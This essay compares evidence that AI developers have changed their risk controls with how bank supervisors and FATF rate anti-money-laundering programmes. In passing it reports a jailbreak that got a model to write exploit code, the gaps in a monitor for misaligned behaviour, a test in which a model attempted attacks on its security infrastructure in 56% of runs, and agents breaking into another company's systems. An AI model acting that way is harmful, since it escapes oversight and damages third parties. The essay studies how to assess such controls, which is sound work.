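# What Evidence Shows That an AI Developer Has Changed Its Risk Controls, Not Just Acknowledged a Risk

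## Knowing about a risk and controlling it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a handful exist, and much of what outsiders know about the dangers of these models comes from the developers' own policies, test reports and incident accounts. These documents can show that a developer knows about a risk, but a regulator also needs to find out whether the developer has put controls in place and whether they work. Bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for decades in combating money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income.

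Two publications from 2026 illustrate the difference. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on September 3, states that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could find previously unknown security holes and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems and without step-by-step human direction. On its own, that statement acknowledges a risk but doesn't show that OpenAI changed its controls.

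*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, describes a change to the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model the company had released earlier that month. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model past its protections. It identified several software vulnerabilities for them and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations with the main model and blocks dangerous requests. The new classifier stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests than the old one had. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. The Miami Herald reported that they approved the new ones before the government lifted the export controls it had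 placed on the model.

The 99% figure covers only one technique and comes from Anthropic itself, which already considered the weakness minor because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. But the account describes a particular control, a change to it, a test result, a drawback for users and an outside body that had the chance to disagree, none of which appear in OpenAI's sentence about Astra.

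(The contrast is between kinds of evidence, not between companies. Two days before the overview, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave before-and-after figures of its own: on a set of tests that try to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.)

### Why a statement proves little

A developer can easily publish a statement that its model could help attackers, whether it has rebuilt its monitoring or changed nothing, so the statement alone doesn't show that its controls have changed. Test results from before and after a new classifier was added are harder to produce. A developer without a new classifier would have to invent them, and an outside tester with access to the model could expose the invention.

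Statements about a risk are still useful because they fix a date by which the developer knew and give a regulator a reason to ask what happened next. Sometimes an organisation knows about a risk and leaves its controls largely unchanged. A clear example comes from banking. TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty in October 2024 to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper programme against laundering. *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), published by the IRS, the US tax agency, reports that federal regulators and the bank's own internal auditors had repeatedly raised concerns about its transaction monitoring, the software and staff that look for suspicious payments. But the monitoring stayed effectively static from 2014 through 2022, while senior executives held the budget flat. From January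 2018 to April 2024, the bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, without automated monitoring. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

TD Bank employees knew about the risk and called the bank an "easy target" in internal messages. Parts of the bank's compliance programme also "appeared adequate on paper", according to the IRS. A supervisor who asked only whether the bank understood its exposure and had a written programme could have been satisfied with both answers.

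### Five states of a control

*Stated awareness* is a developer's declaration, in a policy, report or testimony, that it knows of a risk and takes it seriously. A *control* is any technical or organisational measure meant to make a harm less likely or less severe. Controls include many measures outside the model. OpenAI, for instance, encrypted the stored copies of Astra, and it paused some training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into another company's systems. A *safeguard* is a control built into or around an AI model, such as training the model to refuse, a misuse classifier, or account monitoring. A rule about who may start a training run is therefore a control but not a safeguard.

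Between stated awareness and a control that can be relied on lie several steps, and a developer can stop at any of them.

| State | AI example | Banking example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged | A developer writes that its model can produce working cyberattack code. | A bank's risk assessment lists large cash deposits as a laundering risk. |
| Designed | Engineers specify a classifier to block requests for such code. | Compliance staff write a rule that flags repeated large deposits. |
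| Operating | The classifier runs on live traffic, and logs record what it blocks. | The rule runs on every branch's deposits, and analysts work through the alerts. |
| Effective | Skilled testers who attack the live system get little usable help. | Launderers who use cash deposits get caught, or give up on the bank. |
| Sustained | The result holds after a new model release and against new attack techniques. | The rule still catches launderers after the bank adds a new payment service. |

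A *demonstrated control* is one for which evidence shows that it exists, operates, reduces the risk and keeps doing so.

TD Bank mostly stalled between acknowledging the risk and designing anything new to meet it. When a control has been designed but is not fully operating, the reason is often incomplete coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and that can pause a conversation. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Chat Completions, one of the interfaces through which outside software reaches its models. The monitor does run on some requests through another interface, but it cannot connect those requests into one sequence or automatically pause them. Because of these exceptions, which OpenAI disclosed itself, a complete account of the monitor's operation has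 to include where it runs.

A control can also run everywhere and achieve little. OpenAI warns that its monitor may miss misaligned behaviour (actions outside what the user or developer intended) and that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. Nor does a good test result show that a control works if the test never exercised it. OpenAI built a "honeypot" test from very hard hacking exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The production safeguards were switched off or only observing, so the result is encouraging evidence about Astra's training but doesn't show whether the monitor would have stopped Sol. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable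 across settings.

Sustaining a control may be the hardest part for AI developers, because the models they need to control keep changing. TD Bank introduced the payment service Zelle without making sure that its existing monitoring covered the service. An AI developer replaces the model itself, sometimes within months. Some of OpenAI's classifiers read patterns in a model's internal activity, and since those patterns differ between models, the company has to train and tune the classifiers afresh for each one. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next. OpenAI does rerun old attacks against new models, and it found no material regressions when it did so for Astra. Such reruns are the right sort of evidence that a control has been sustained, though they only cover attacks that somebody has already found.

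### What auditors already separate

Financial auditors have long drawn part of this distinction. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Under one of these, *AS 2201*, auditors test a control over financial reporting for both design and operating effectiveness. A control has *design effectiveness* if it would meet its objective when competent people with the necessary authority operate it as prescribed. It has *operating effectiveness* if it actually operates as designed and the person performing it has that authority and competence.

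The PCAOB also ranks the auditor's methods by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching the work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. A developer's published statement that it is aware of a risk is roughly an answer to a question it chose for itself, so it ranks no higher than asking staff.

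The PCAOB also gives more weight to tests that cover a longer period. If a company replaces a control before its assessment date, it can rely on the new control only once that control has run long enough for the auditor to test it. By that standard, Anthropic's classifier, which the company trained and released within three weeks, was a good start but had no track record.

In an audit, testing "operating effectiveness" means checking that a control runs as designed. The auditor infers from the quality of the design that the control will prevent or detect errors, so the term differs slightly from "effective" in the table above. The inference is fair for many accounting controls. If a clerk compares two ledgers line by line, anyone can see which discrepancies the comparison will catch. But nobody can tell a classifier's success rate from its specification; testers have to attack it and count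 how many attacks it catches. This is why effectiveness is a separate state for AI, followed by sustained performance.

US banking regulators are moving towards a distinction like the auditors'. In April 2026 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed to distinguish failures to *establish* an anti-laundering programme from failures to *maintain* it. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), establishing a programme means designing it and updating it as risks change, while maintaining it means carrying it out in practice. FinCEN wants to stop examiners from confusing criticism of the design with criticism of the day-to-day work. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), the Federal Reserve issued a matching proposal in July, and FinCEN's rule was still not final in late October.

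### The institutions and their documents

Private firms do most of the work required by anti-money laundering (AML) law and practice. According to *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018), banks must check who their customers are, monitor transactions, restrict suspect accounts and report suspicious activity to law enforcement. Public agencies called bank supervisors examine whether each bank meets these duties. In the United States, they include the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. FinCEN administers the main US AML statute, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970.

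The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. It has 38 member jurisdictions and two regional organisations, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity. FATF issues 40 Recommendations on the laws and institutions a country should have, and it runs peer reviews in which members from several countries assess another. Reviewers look at a country's rules and its results separately, as FATF explains in *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*.

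A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Under its own, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI classed Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", a level that requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. A *system card* is a developer's published report on a particular model, with test results and a description of the safeguards. It need not contain everything the developer knows. For example, the safeguards section of the Astra card is a public summary of an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. A *safety case* is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that this argument must be about the outcome, so it is not enough to show that the developer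 followed its own framework or used the best available tests.

A safety framework is mainly evidence that a developer has acknowledged a risk and designed controls for it. A system card can add evidence that those controls are in use and have an effect, depending on what the developer includes.

### Why compare AI with money laundering

AML is one of several possible models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) draws lessons for governing AI models in use from financial transaction monitoring, drug-safety monitoring and aviation safety reporting. Three features make the AML comparison especially apt for judging controls.

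Banks and AI developers both hold information that their supervisors need. A bank sees its customers' payments and a developer sees its users' conversations, so the supervisor depends on what the firm records and hands over. Both also face adversaries who adapt. When a firm blocks a laundering route or a hacking request, people look for a way around the block. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian espionage actor whose AI-assisted workflow automatically rebuilt its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Against such adversaries, a control can become ineffective even if the firm hasn't changed it.

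Most of the harm is also hidden. Successful laundering looks like ordinary business, and successful misuse of a model can too, since a user can spread individually harmless steps across sessions, accounts and products. Counts of detected incidents are therefore an unreliable measure of harm. TD Bank instructed branches to stop filing internal reports about certain suspicious customers, so fewer reports from those branches would not have meant less laundering. Similarly, if an AI developer detects fewer misuse cases, that may not mean there is less misuse.

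The comparison has limits, partly because AML supervisors have had decades to learn what a failing programme looks like. AI safety frameworks are newer. When Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024, four of the sixteen companies that had promised to publish one had done so. Banks are also numerous and broadly alike, so a supervisor can compare one with its peers and notice that it reports unusually little. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and their models and products differ, so there is hardly a normal range to compare them against.

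AML specialists also have *typologies*, catalogues of the known ways to launder money. The networks at TD Bank used shell accounts, accounts in other people's names, and US deposits followed by quick withdrawals from cash machines in Colombia. A bank can write a monitoring rule for such a pattern, and an examiner can check whether the rule flags it. The catalogue for AI misuse is thin. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe even the severity of a jailbreak (a technique, like Amazon's, that gets past a model's safeguards), and it was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The pace also differs. FATF's current round of reviews follows a six-year cycle, while Fable 5 was released, bypassed, repaired and re-released in just over three weeks.

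The last limit is AML's own record. Compliance costs tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide, but *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) cites policy research by Nazzari and Reuter that found little evidence that laundering has become more costly or difficult. That research described the system's main output as intelligence, not prevention. AML is therefore more useful for suggesting questions to ask a firm about its controls than for showing that asking them reduces the harm.

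## How FATF rates results separately from rules

FATF's reviewers give each country two sets of ratings. Forty ratings, one for each Recommendation, cover *technical compliance*, meaning whether the required laws, powers and institutions are in place. Eleven more cover *effectiveness*, meaning how well the country achieves in practice a set of results that FATF calls *Immediate Outcomes*. If a country has excellent laws but poor results, the reviewers publish both findings and don't average them.

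FATF has rated countries this way since 2013. Its Methodology covers what assessors look for and how they grade it, and its Procedures cover who does what, by when, and what happens to a country afterwards. FATF wrote the current Procedures (FATF, 2022) for its fifth round of reviews, which began in 2024. It amended the Procedures in June 2026 and the Methodology in October 2026.

### From the schedule to the published report

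FATF calls one of these reviews a *mutual evaluation*. The Plenary, the meeting of members that makes FATF's decisions, chooses the order in which countries are reviewed. Under FATF's Procedures (2024), the main consideration is the date of a country's last report, ideally with a gap of five to eleven years. The Plenary also weighs the country's risk and the size of its economy and financial sector. The order matters because the Plenary normally discusses only two or three reports per meeting.

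The evaluation begins when the country submits a written account of its laws and institutions, about 15 months before the Plenary is due to discuss the report. For a June Plenary, the deadline is March 1 of the previous year. That date also determines which version of the standards applies, and FATF checks the country against later revisions during follow-up. Both sides therefore know early which standards apply, which is useful because the standards change often.

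FATF then assembles a team of specialists in law, financial supervision and law enforcement, mostly officials from other member countries. The team starts with risk scoping, which means using the country's own risk assessment and the size and structure of its financial sector to decide which areas to examine most closely. If the country's banks hold fortunes for foreign clients, assessors need to focus on private banking and perhaps spend little time on casinos. FATF wants assessors to concentrate on the largest risks because a country could otherwise fill its record with easy convictions from low-risk areas.

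The team then does a desk review, comparing the country's laws with the detailed criteria under each Recommendation, and the country comments on a draft of the results. Most of this work doesn't require travel. The country also makes a second submission, in which it uses statistics and cases to argue that it achieves each Immediate Outcome.

The assessors then visit the country to test that argument. They interview ministries, supervisors, police, prosecutors and the financial intelligence unit, the agency that receives banks' reports of suspicious transactions. They also interview banks and other firms, generally without a government official present if that might make people less open. If a supervisor claims to inspect banks rigorously, the banks' compliance staff can describe the last inspection. The visit also sets a deadline for legislation to count toward the ratings. The assessors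 can mention a bill that is still before parliament, but they give no credit for it.

After the visit, the team drafts a report with ratings and recommended corrections. The country comments again, and reviewers from outside the team check the draft for quality and for consistency with reports on other countries. The most important disagreements go to the Plenary, where members can change a rating. The Plenary then adopts the report, an executive summary and a list of priority corrections, which makes the report FATF's own and not just the assessors' opinion. Another quality check follows before publication. The members who vote are governments that have been or will be assessed themselves, so they understand the work but also have an interest in how strict the ratings are.

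### The two scales

Both scales have four grades.

| Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
| --- | --- |
| Compliant: no shortcomings | High: the outcome is achieved to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant: only minor shortcomings | Substantial: achieved to a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant: moderate shortcomings | Moderate: achieved to some extent; major improvements needed |
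| Non-compliant: major shortcomings | Low: not achieved, or achieved to a negligible extent; fundamental improvements needed |

(Assessors can also mark a Recommendation "not applicable" where a country's structure makes it irrelevant.)

The grades on the two scales aren't exactly equivalent. A minor flaw in a law keeps a country from getting the top grade for technical compliance, but a system that needs minor improvements can still have a "high" level of effectiveness. A "low" level covers negligible results as well as none at all.

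Recommendation 27, on the powers of supervisors, shows what technical compliance covers. Assessors check that supervisors can monitor financial firms, inspect them, compel them to produce information, and penalise them. A parliament can create all of these powers with one act. If supervisors then inspect no firms, the powers still exist in law, and the failure should appear in the effectiveness rating.

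### What assessors ask about supervisors and banks

FATF arranges its outcomes in three tiers. The top tier is the general aim of protecting the financial system and the economy from money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. The second tier has three intermediate outcomes, and the third has eleven Immediate Outcomes, the only ones FATF rates. FATF's effectiveness ratings therefore measure results more closely tied to the authorities' work, such as whether banks detect and report suspicious payments. They don't directly measure how much money criminals launder, which nobody can measure well.

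FATF gives assessors four kinds of help with each Immediate Outcome. A short description of an effective system serves as the benchmark. The *core issues* are questions the assessors must answer, and they base their conclusions mainly on the answers. *Examples of information* are the statistics, documents and cases that could support an answer. *Examples of specific factors* are the usual parts of a working system, such as staff, powers and procedures, which assessors use to work out why a country succeeds or fails. Neither set of examples is a checklist, and a country can achieve an outcome with an unusual arrangement.

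Immediate Outcome 3 covers financial firms and the agencies that supervise them. Since the 2022 revision, these firms have included virtual asset service providers, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. Under the 2013 Methodology, supervision and the firms' own precautions were separate outcomes. FATF now combines them in one outcome for the financial sector and in another for lawyers, estate agents, casinos and similar businesses. This makes it harder for a country to get a good rating for active supervision if its banks still accept suspicious customers without proper checks.

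The table below summarizes the core issues and gives examples of the data that assessors might look for. The last column shows why these numbers alone don't determine a rating.

| What assessors ask | Data that could help answer it | What the data can leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do licensing checks stop criminals from owning or running financial firms? | Applications refused, licences withdrawn, unlicensed firms discovered | Few refusals could mean honest applicants or weak checks. |
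| Do supervisors know which sectors and firms carry the most risk? | Risk models, inspection manuals, figures on firms and their cross-border business | Staff may own a good risk model and ignore it. |
| Do they supervise according to that risk? | Frequency, scope and type of inspections; breaches found | A large total may consist of easy visits to small firms. |
| Do firms understand their risks and apply the required precautions? | Internal reviews, customers turned away after incomplete identity checks, number and value of suspicious transaction reports, time taken to file them | More reports could mean better detection or more caution about being blamed. |
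| Do penalties and corrective orders change what firms do? | Fines, reprimands, orders, and cases where compliance later improved | Compliance may have improved for other reasons. |

Suppose a country's supervisor carried out 300 inspections last year and issued 40 fines. The assessors would break those numbers down. They might find that 250 of the inspections were at small credit unions, that nobody had visited the three banks with the most foreign clients for five years, and that most of the fined firms had committed the same breach again. The country would then do poorly on two core issues despite the supervisor's activity. The specific factors might explain why. For example, the supervisor might have only four inspectors who know private banking, or need a minister's permission to open a large case. The assessors could use that explanation to recommend a correction, but it wouldn't excuse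 the result.

The question of whether penalties change behaviour is the closest to what an AI regulator would need to ask. To answer it, the supervisor has to show what firms did before and after the penalties, because a list of fines shows only what the supervisor did. Anthropic's account of its Fable 5 classifier made roughly this kind of before-and-after comparison, though a regulator following FATF's approach would want results for many techniques over a longer period.

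### Who has to prove effectiveness

Under paragraph 49 of FATF's October 2025 Methodology, a country must demonstrate that its system is effective. If it doesn't supply the evidence, assessors have to find the system "not effective".

Without this rule, a government with embarrassing inspection figures would benefit from withholding them or ceasing to collect them. The rule removes most of that advantage. An AI regulator that adopted it would conclude that a developer with no logs of its classifier's decisions hadn't shown that the classifier works.

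The rule has drawbacks. Assessors may give a poor rating to a system that works but is poorly documented. FATF's guidance on the outcome for terrorist-financing investigations also warns assessors that some material is sensitive and that countries may be unwilling or unable to disclose it. AI developers have a similar problem, because a full record of successful attacks on a safeguard would help attackers. FATF's examples of acceptable information include "sanitised" cases, with identifying details removed. Removing those details would only partly solve the problem for AI, since the dangerous part of a record may be the attack method rather than the name of whoever used it.

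A finding of "not effective" can also mean either that assessors saw the system fail or that they did not see enough to conclude that it works. Both are good reasons to withhold a favourable rating, but in the first case the control needs repair, while in the second only the records may need work. A regulator that borrowed paragraph 49 would do well to record which of the two it had found.

FATF assesses results against a country's risks, so a country with little exposure to terrorist financing may have few prosecutions without having a bad system. Similarly, a safeguard that keeps an AI model from helping with biological weapons could go for years without stopping a serious attempt. The developer would then have to show in another way that it works, most obviously through tests.

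FATF says in paragraph 53 that assessors cannot assume that a technically compliant country is also effective. But a country with seriously deficient laws is unlikely to have an effective system. A supervisor with no legal power to fine banks, for instance, can't use fines to deter them. The same pattern probably holds for AI developers. A company with no written rule about pausing a training run might still pause one in a crisis, but outsiders would have little reason to expect it to do so again. A written rule makes a pause more likely, but it doesn't show that the company will follow the rule when pausing is expensive.

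FATF also cautions, in paragraph 61, that a high level of output does not always serve the outcome. Suspicious transaction reports are the obvious example. A bank that fears punishment for missing something can report every slightly odd payment, which raises its total but leaves analysts at the financial intelligence unit sorting through irrelevant reports. The AI counterpart might be the number of accounts a developer bans for misuse, which could rise just because the developer broadened its definition of misuse.

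Paragraph 64 concerns controls that depend on several steps in sequence, where failure at one step can defeat the whole. A bank files a report, the financial intelligence unit analyses it, the police investigate, a prosecutor brings charges and a court confiscates the money. Suppose four of these five steps succeed in 90% of cases, but the police take up only 10% of the cases they receive. The average success rate of the steps is 74%, which sounds respectable. The share of cases that get all the way through is

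0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.066,

or about 7%, if success at one step doesn't affect the chances at the next. Improving any of the four good steps would barely help. The assessors therefore can't average the parts. They have to find the weakest step and ask how much it matters to the outcome.

Controls on AI misuse also often depend on a series of steps. A classifier flags a conversation, a reviewer reads it, the developer closes the account, and something stops the user from opening another. If the reviewers are weeks behind, a better classifier only makes their queue longer. Similarly, OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra could not automatically pause requests on one interface, so figures on how well it detects bad behaviour would be weak evidence of what happens there.

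### Deciding that a weakness has been fixed

The evaluation report ends with recommendations, and FATF calls the most important ones *Key Recommended Actions*. A country normally receives two or three for an Immediate Outcome. Each must be measurable and have a deadline by which the country has to complete it. "Strengthen the supervision of banks" would not qualify, because a country could claim success after one training course. An invented example that would qualify is "Within three years, inspect every bank in the highest risk category and verify that each has corrected the serious breaches found", because assessors can count those banks and read the files.

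Limiting the number of priorities forces the assessors to choose. A country with thirty recommendations of equal weight can complete the twenty easiest and report that it has done two-thirds of the work. That is harder with two or three priorities per outcome, but the country may concentrate on those few actions and neglect the rest.

Countries have three years after the evaluation to address the deficiencies. If they fail, they automatically face a range of measures, and FATF may publicly raise concerns about the remaining deficiencies. FATF rates progress on each Key Recommended Action as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. Only measures "in force and effect" count, so a draft law, a budget request or a signed contract for new software does not count by itself. Most AI developers' announcements about planned safeguards would not meet this standard. For an action aimed at effectiveness,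 the country must also show the change in practice, since a law can be in force while nobody enforces it.

How closely anyone checks the country's claims depends on how badly it did in the evaluation. In a 2022 handout, FATF describes three tracks:

- *Regular follow-up* is the lightest. The country reports on its own progress after three years.
- *Enhanced follow-up* is for countries that need major improvements. They also report after three years, but experts analyse the report.
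- The third track is for countries that need fundamental improvements. FATF's International Co-operation Review Group, made up of members' officials, examines their progress a year after the evaluation and asks for further reports as needed.

Countries in regular follow-up therefore assess their own progress on effectiveness. This is a sensible way to save expert time, since these countries did comparatively well to begin with. But a claim to have fixed a weakness in practice may get no independent check for years, and a self-report is weaker evidence than the evaluation that found the weakness. Follow-up is stricter for technical compliance. Experts can re-rate a country's compliance with a Recommendation, and in some cases they must. This may be partly because they can do most of that work from documents, while judging effectiveness takes a team and a visit.

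For the same reason, a country's ratings for the eleven Immediate Outcomes do not change until its next full evaluation. Earlier rounds took about ten years on average, but even in the current six-year cycle, a country rated "moderate" for supervision could carry out its Key Recommended Actions in the first year and still have that rating five years later. A good rating would also stay in place if standards slipped soon after the evaluation, so a rating's date matters when it is used as evidence.

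The system is too new to show whether these actions produce lasting change. FATF adopted its first two reports under the new round, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), so the first three-year reports are not due until late 2028. It added reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026 (FATF, 2026). FATF has a longer record with countries on its monitoring list, which face a stricter process.

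### Leaving the grey list

Countries that the International Co-operation Review Group reviews can be placed under *increased monitoring*. Journalists and bankers call the list of these countries the "grey list". A country on it has promised to follow an action plan to fix serious deficiencies within agreed deadlines. FATF's *grey list* (2026), issued on June 19, encourages FATF members to consider the listed deficiencies when they assess risk, but does not call for extra checks on customers from these countries. The pressure on these countries comes from publicity and from how banks and investors interpret it.

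Kuwait's case shows why FATF may list a country that has already changed many of its rules. When FATF listed Kuwait in February 2026, the country had made significant progress on the vast majority of the recommendations in its evaluation. It had adopted a new national strategy and improved its legal framework for financial sanctions. The remaining work was mostly practical. Kuwait had to do more to help estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones report suspicious transactions, make sure its register of company owners was accurate, and investigate and prosecute more laundering cases involving cash carried across its borders.

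A country leaves the list in three steps. FATF first decides, based on its own analysis and the country's reports, that the country has "substantially completed" its action plan. Assessors then visit to verify that the country has begun implementing its reforms and is sustaining them, and that the political commitment to continue remains. If they are satisfied, the Plenary can remove the country.

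Monaco went through all three in 2026. It had joined the list in June 2024, and two years later FATF made the initial finding that it had substantially completed its plan. The June statement credits Monaco with six groups of reforms:

- It improved its understanding of the risks from laundering and from income tax fraud committed abroad.
- It sustained an increase in requests to other countries to find and seize criminal assets.
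- It made more use of penalties for breaches of the laundering rules and of the rules on disclosing who owns companies.
- It finished expanding the resources of its financial intelligence unit and improved the quality and speed of suspicious transaction reports.
- It gave investigating judges and prosecutors more resources, and its courts applied dissuasive penalties for laundering.
- It seized more property suspected of coming from crime.

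These reforms are different kinds of evidence. More staff for the financial intelligence unit is an investment that helps only if the staff do useful work. Requests to other countries show activity, and FATF asked for a sustained increase, so a burst of letters just before the review would not be enough. Seized property is closer to a result because criminals lose the use of it. None of the six reforms directly measures how much money criminals launder through Monaco, but together they make it much harder to argue that the country has only changed its laws.

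*Monaco reports major progress in anti-money laundering fight, FATF plans on-site visit* (Brodie, 2026) reported on September 11 that the visit was being prepared. FATF removed Monaco from the list on October 30, and Monaco's government announced the removal the same day. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo had received the same initial finding in June. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reported that they were removed along with Monaco. Vietnam stayed on the list, with a warning about its slow progress.

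All four countries with that finding in June were off the list in October. This could mean that the on-site check is a formality, but it could equally mean that FATF sends assessors only when the paper record is already strong, and four cases are too few to tell which. Either way, a government that expects inspectors should have less to gain from exaggerating in its reports. FATF also kept the check when a visit was difficult. When it made its initial finding on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it noted the public health situation there and said it would monitor developments so that assessors could visit safely.

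Other countries stay on the list after their deadlines expire, even when they have made progress. Haiti made its commitment in June 2021 and Cameroon in June 2023. By June 2026, all of their deadlines had expired with work remaining. FATF acknowledged their progress but kept both on the list.

The test for removal from the grey list is still less demanding than a test of effectiveness. FATF checks that a country has substantially completed its plan and that reforms have begun and are continuing. It doesn't re-rate the Immediate Outcomes, so a country can leave the list and later receive a "moderate" or "low" rating for some of the same work. Assessors may also have only a short period in which to see reforms sustained. Monaco was removed 28 months after its commitment, and some of its reforms must have been in place for much less time than that.

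The check on political commitment is unusual because it concerns what a government will do in the future. Ministers can easily promise to continue reforming, so FATF asks for that commitment only alongside reforms that assessors can inspect. A regulator could likewise treat a developer's promises as a reason to expect a working control to last, but never as a substitute for the control.

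## What FATF ratings have found and what they miss

By the end of 2021, FATF and its regional partner bodies had reviewed 120 of 205 jurisdictions in the fourth round of evaluations, the first to rate results separately from rules. The *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (FATF, April 2022) combined those ratings and found that countries had become much better at passing laws than at getting results from them. It reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that on average only 21% earned one of the top two grades for effectiveness.

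| Countries and subject | Top two grades for rules | Top two grades for results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FATF members, average | 85% | 43% |
| Other countries, average | 73% | 14% |
| All countries, average | 76% | 21% |
| All countries, beneficial ownership | 52% | 9% |

The *beneficial owners* of a company or trust are the people who really own or control it. About half of the countries had adequate rules for identifying them, but fewer than one in ten applied those rules effectively. Prevention by private firms, which includes checking customers and reporting suspicious payments, was even weaker. FATF rated it low or moderate in 97% of the 120 countries. Only 10% had effective supervision.

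### How much of the gap is awareness without control

Over 80% of FATF's own members received one of the top two grades on Immediate Outcome 1, which covers understanding the country's risks and coordinating a response, compared with 19% of other countries. Those percentages fit 24 of 29 members and 17 of 91 others. If 97% of the 120 countries had a low or moderate grade for prevention, only about four can have had a higher one. So at least 20 of the 24 members with a good grade for risk had a low or moderate grade for prevention.

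These grades are weaker evidence of awareness without control than they seem. A good grade on Immediate Outcome 1 reflects policies as well as knowledge. The two grades also describe different people, since government agencies assess national risks while banks, lawyers and estate agents do most of the prevention. FATF found that large international financial firms generally understood their risks, but small ones and the non-financial sector generally did not. Some of the failure therefore came from firms that didn't understand risks their governments knew about. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team may know about a risk that the engineers connecting the model to a new product have never considered, so a regulator would need to question both.

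Nor does the 97% mean that prevention failed almost everywhere. It includes every country with a "moderate" grade, one step above the bottom.

The way FATF compiled the figures also widens the gap. It updated countries' technical ratings after follow-up reviews but left their effectiveness ratings as they were at the evaluation. For Recommendation 1, on assessing risk, just over half of the countries had satisfactory rules when first rated, and re-ratings raised that to 75%. About 34% of all countries did well on the matching Immediate Outcome. The gap is about 41 percentage points with the updated figures, but only about 17 with ratings from the same date. A regulator who re-scored an AI developer's policies every few months and its safeguards every few years would create the same distortion.

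FATF attributed many of the low grades to lack of time. In a sample of 59 evaluation reports, more than half of the countries had just completed their first risk assessment, and many hadn't yet turned the findings into policy. If FATF is right, results should improve once countries have had several years to act.

### What the current round has found so far

The first reports of the current round allow an early check. Latvia's evaluation was the first anywhere under the 2022 Methodology, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL sixth round mutual evaluation report on Latvia* (2026). MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe committee that evaluates countries by FATF's methods, published the report in February 2026, two months after FATF published its reports on Belgium and Malaysia. FATF adopted three more reports that month, on Austria, Italy and Singapore, and published its report on the United States on December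 1 (FATF, 2026).

| Immediate Outcome | Belgium | Malaysia | Latvia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Understanding risk and coordinating the response | Moderate | Substantial | High |
| 3. Supervision and prevention, financial sector | Moderate | Substantial | Substantial |
| 4. Supervision and prevention, other businesses | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| 7. Investigating and prosecuting laundering | Moderate | Moderate | Substantial |
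| 8. Recovering criminal assets | Moderate | Moderate | High |

ACAMS's *FATF gives Belgium mixed review* (2025) reports that Belgium's rules were compliant or largely compliant with 33 of FATF's 40 Recommendations, but that nine of its eleven effectiveness grades were moderate. FATF's *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) found Belgium's understanding of its risks "generally satisfactory", though weaker on virtual assets such as cryptocurrency. The larger reason for the moderate grades was a "persistent lack of resources". Investigators chose cases by "the profitability of opening an investigation", which led them towards assets that were easy to seize and away from complex crimes. Confiscations therefore didn't match the country's risks or its own priorities.

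FATF gave Belgium its top technical grade for supervisors' powers and for sanctions, but it also found "very limited use of administrative sanctions by financial supervisors", who published almost none of their decisions or left out the offender's name. Belgian banks could therefore see little reason to worry about sanctions, even though the law allowed them.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for Belgium's weaknesses in prosecution and confiscation, because FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) gave both the same moderate grades ten years earlier. Belgium's grade for risk understanding and coordination fell from substantial to moderate. That doesn't necessarily mean Belgian officials knew less in 2025, because FATF had changed its Methodology in the meantime and now criticised the resources behind the response. Belgium's grade for international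 cooperation also fell. FATF said that prosecutors outside Brussels had supplied too little data for Belgium to demonstrate that it cooperated systematically. Under the burden-of-proof rule, missing records can lower a grade even if the work hasn't got worse.

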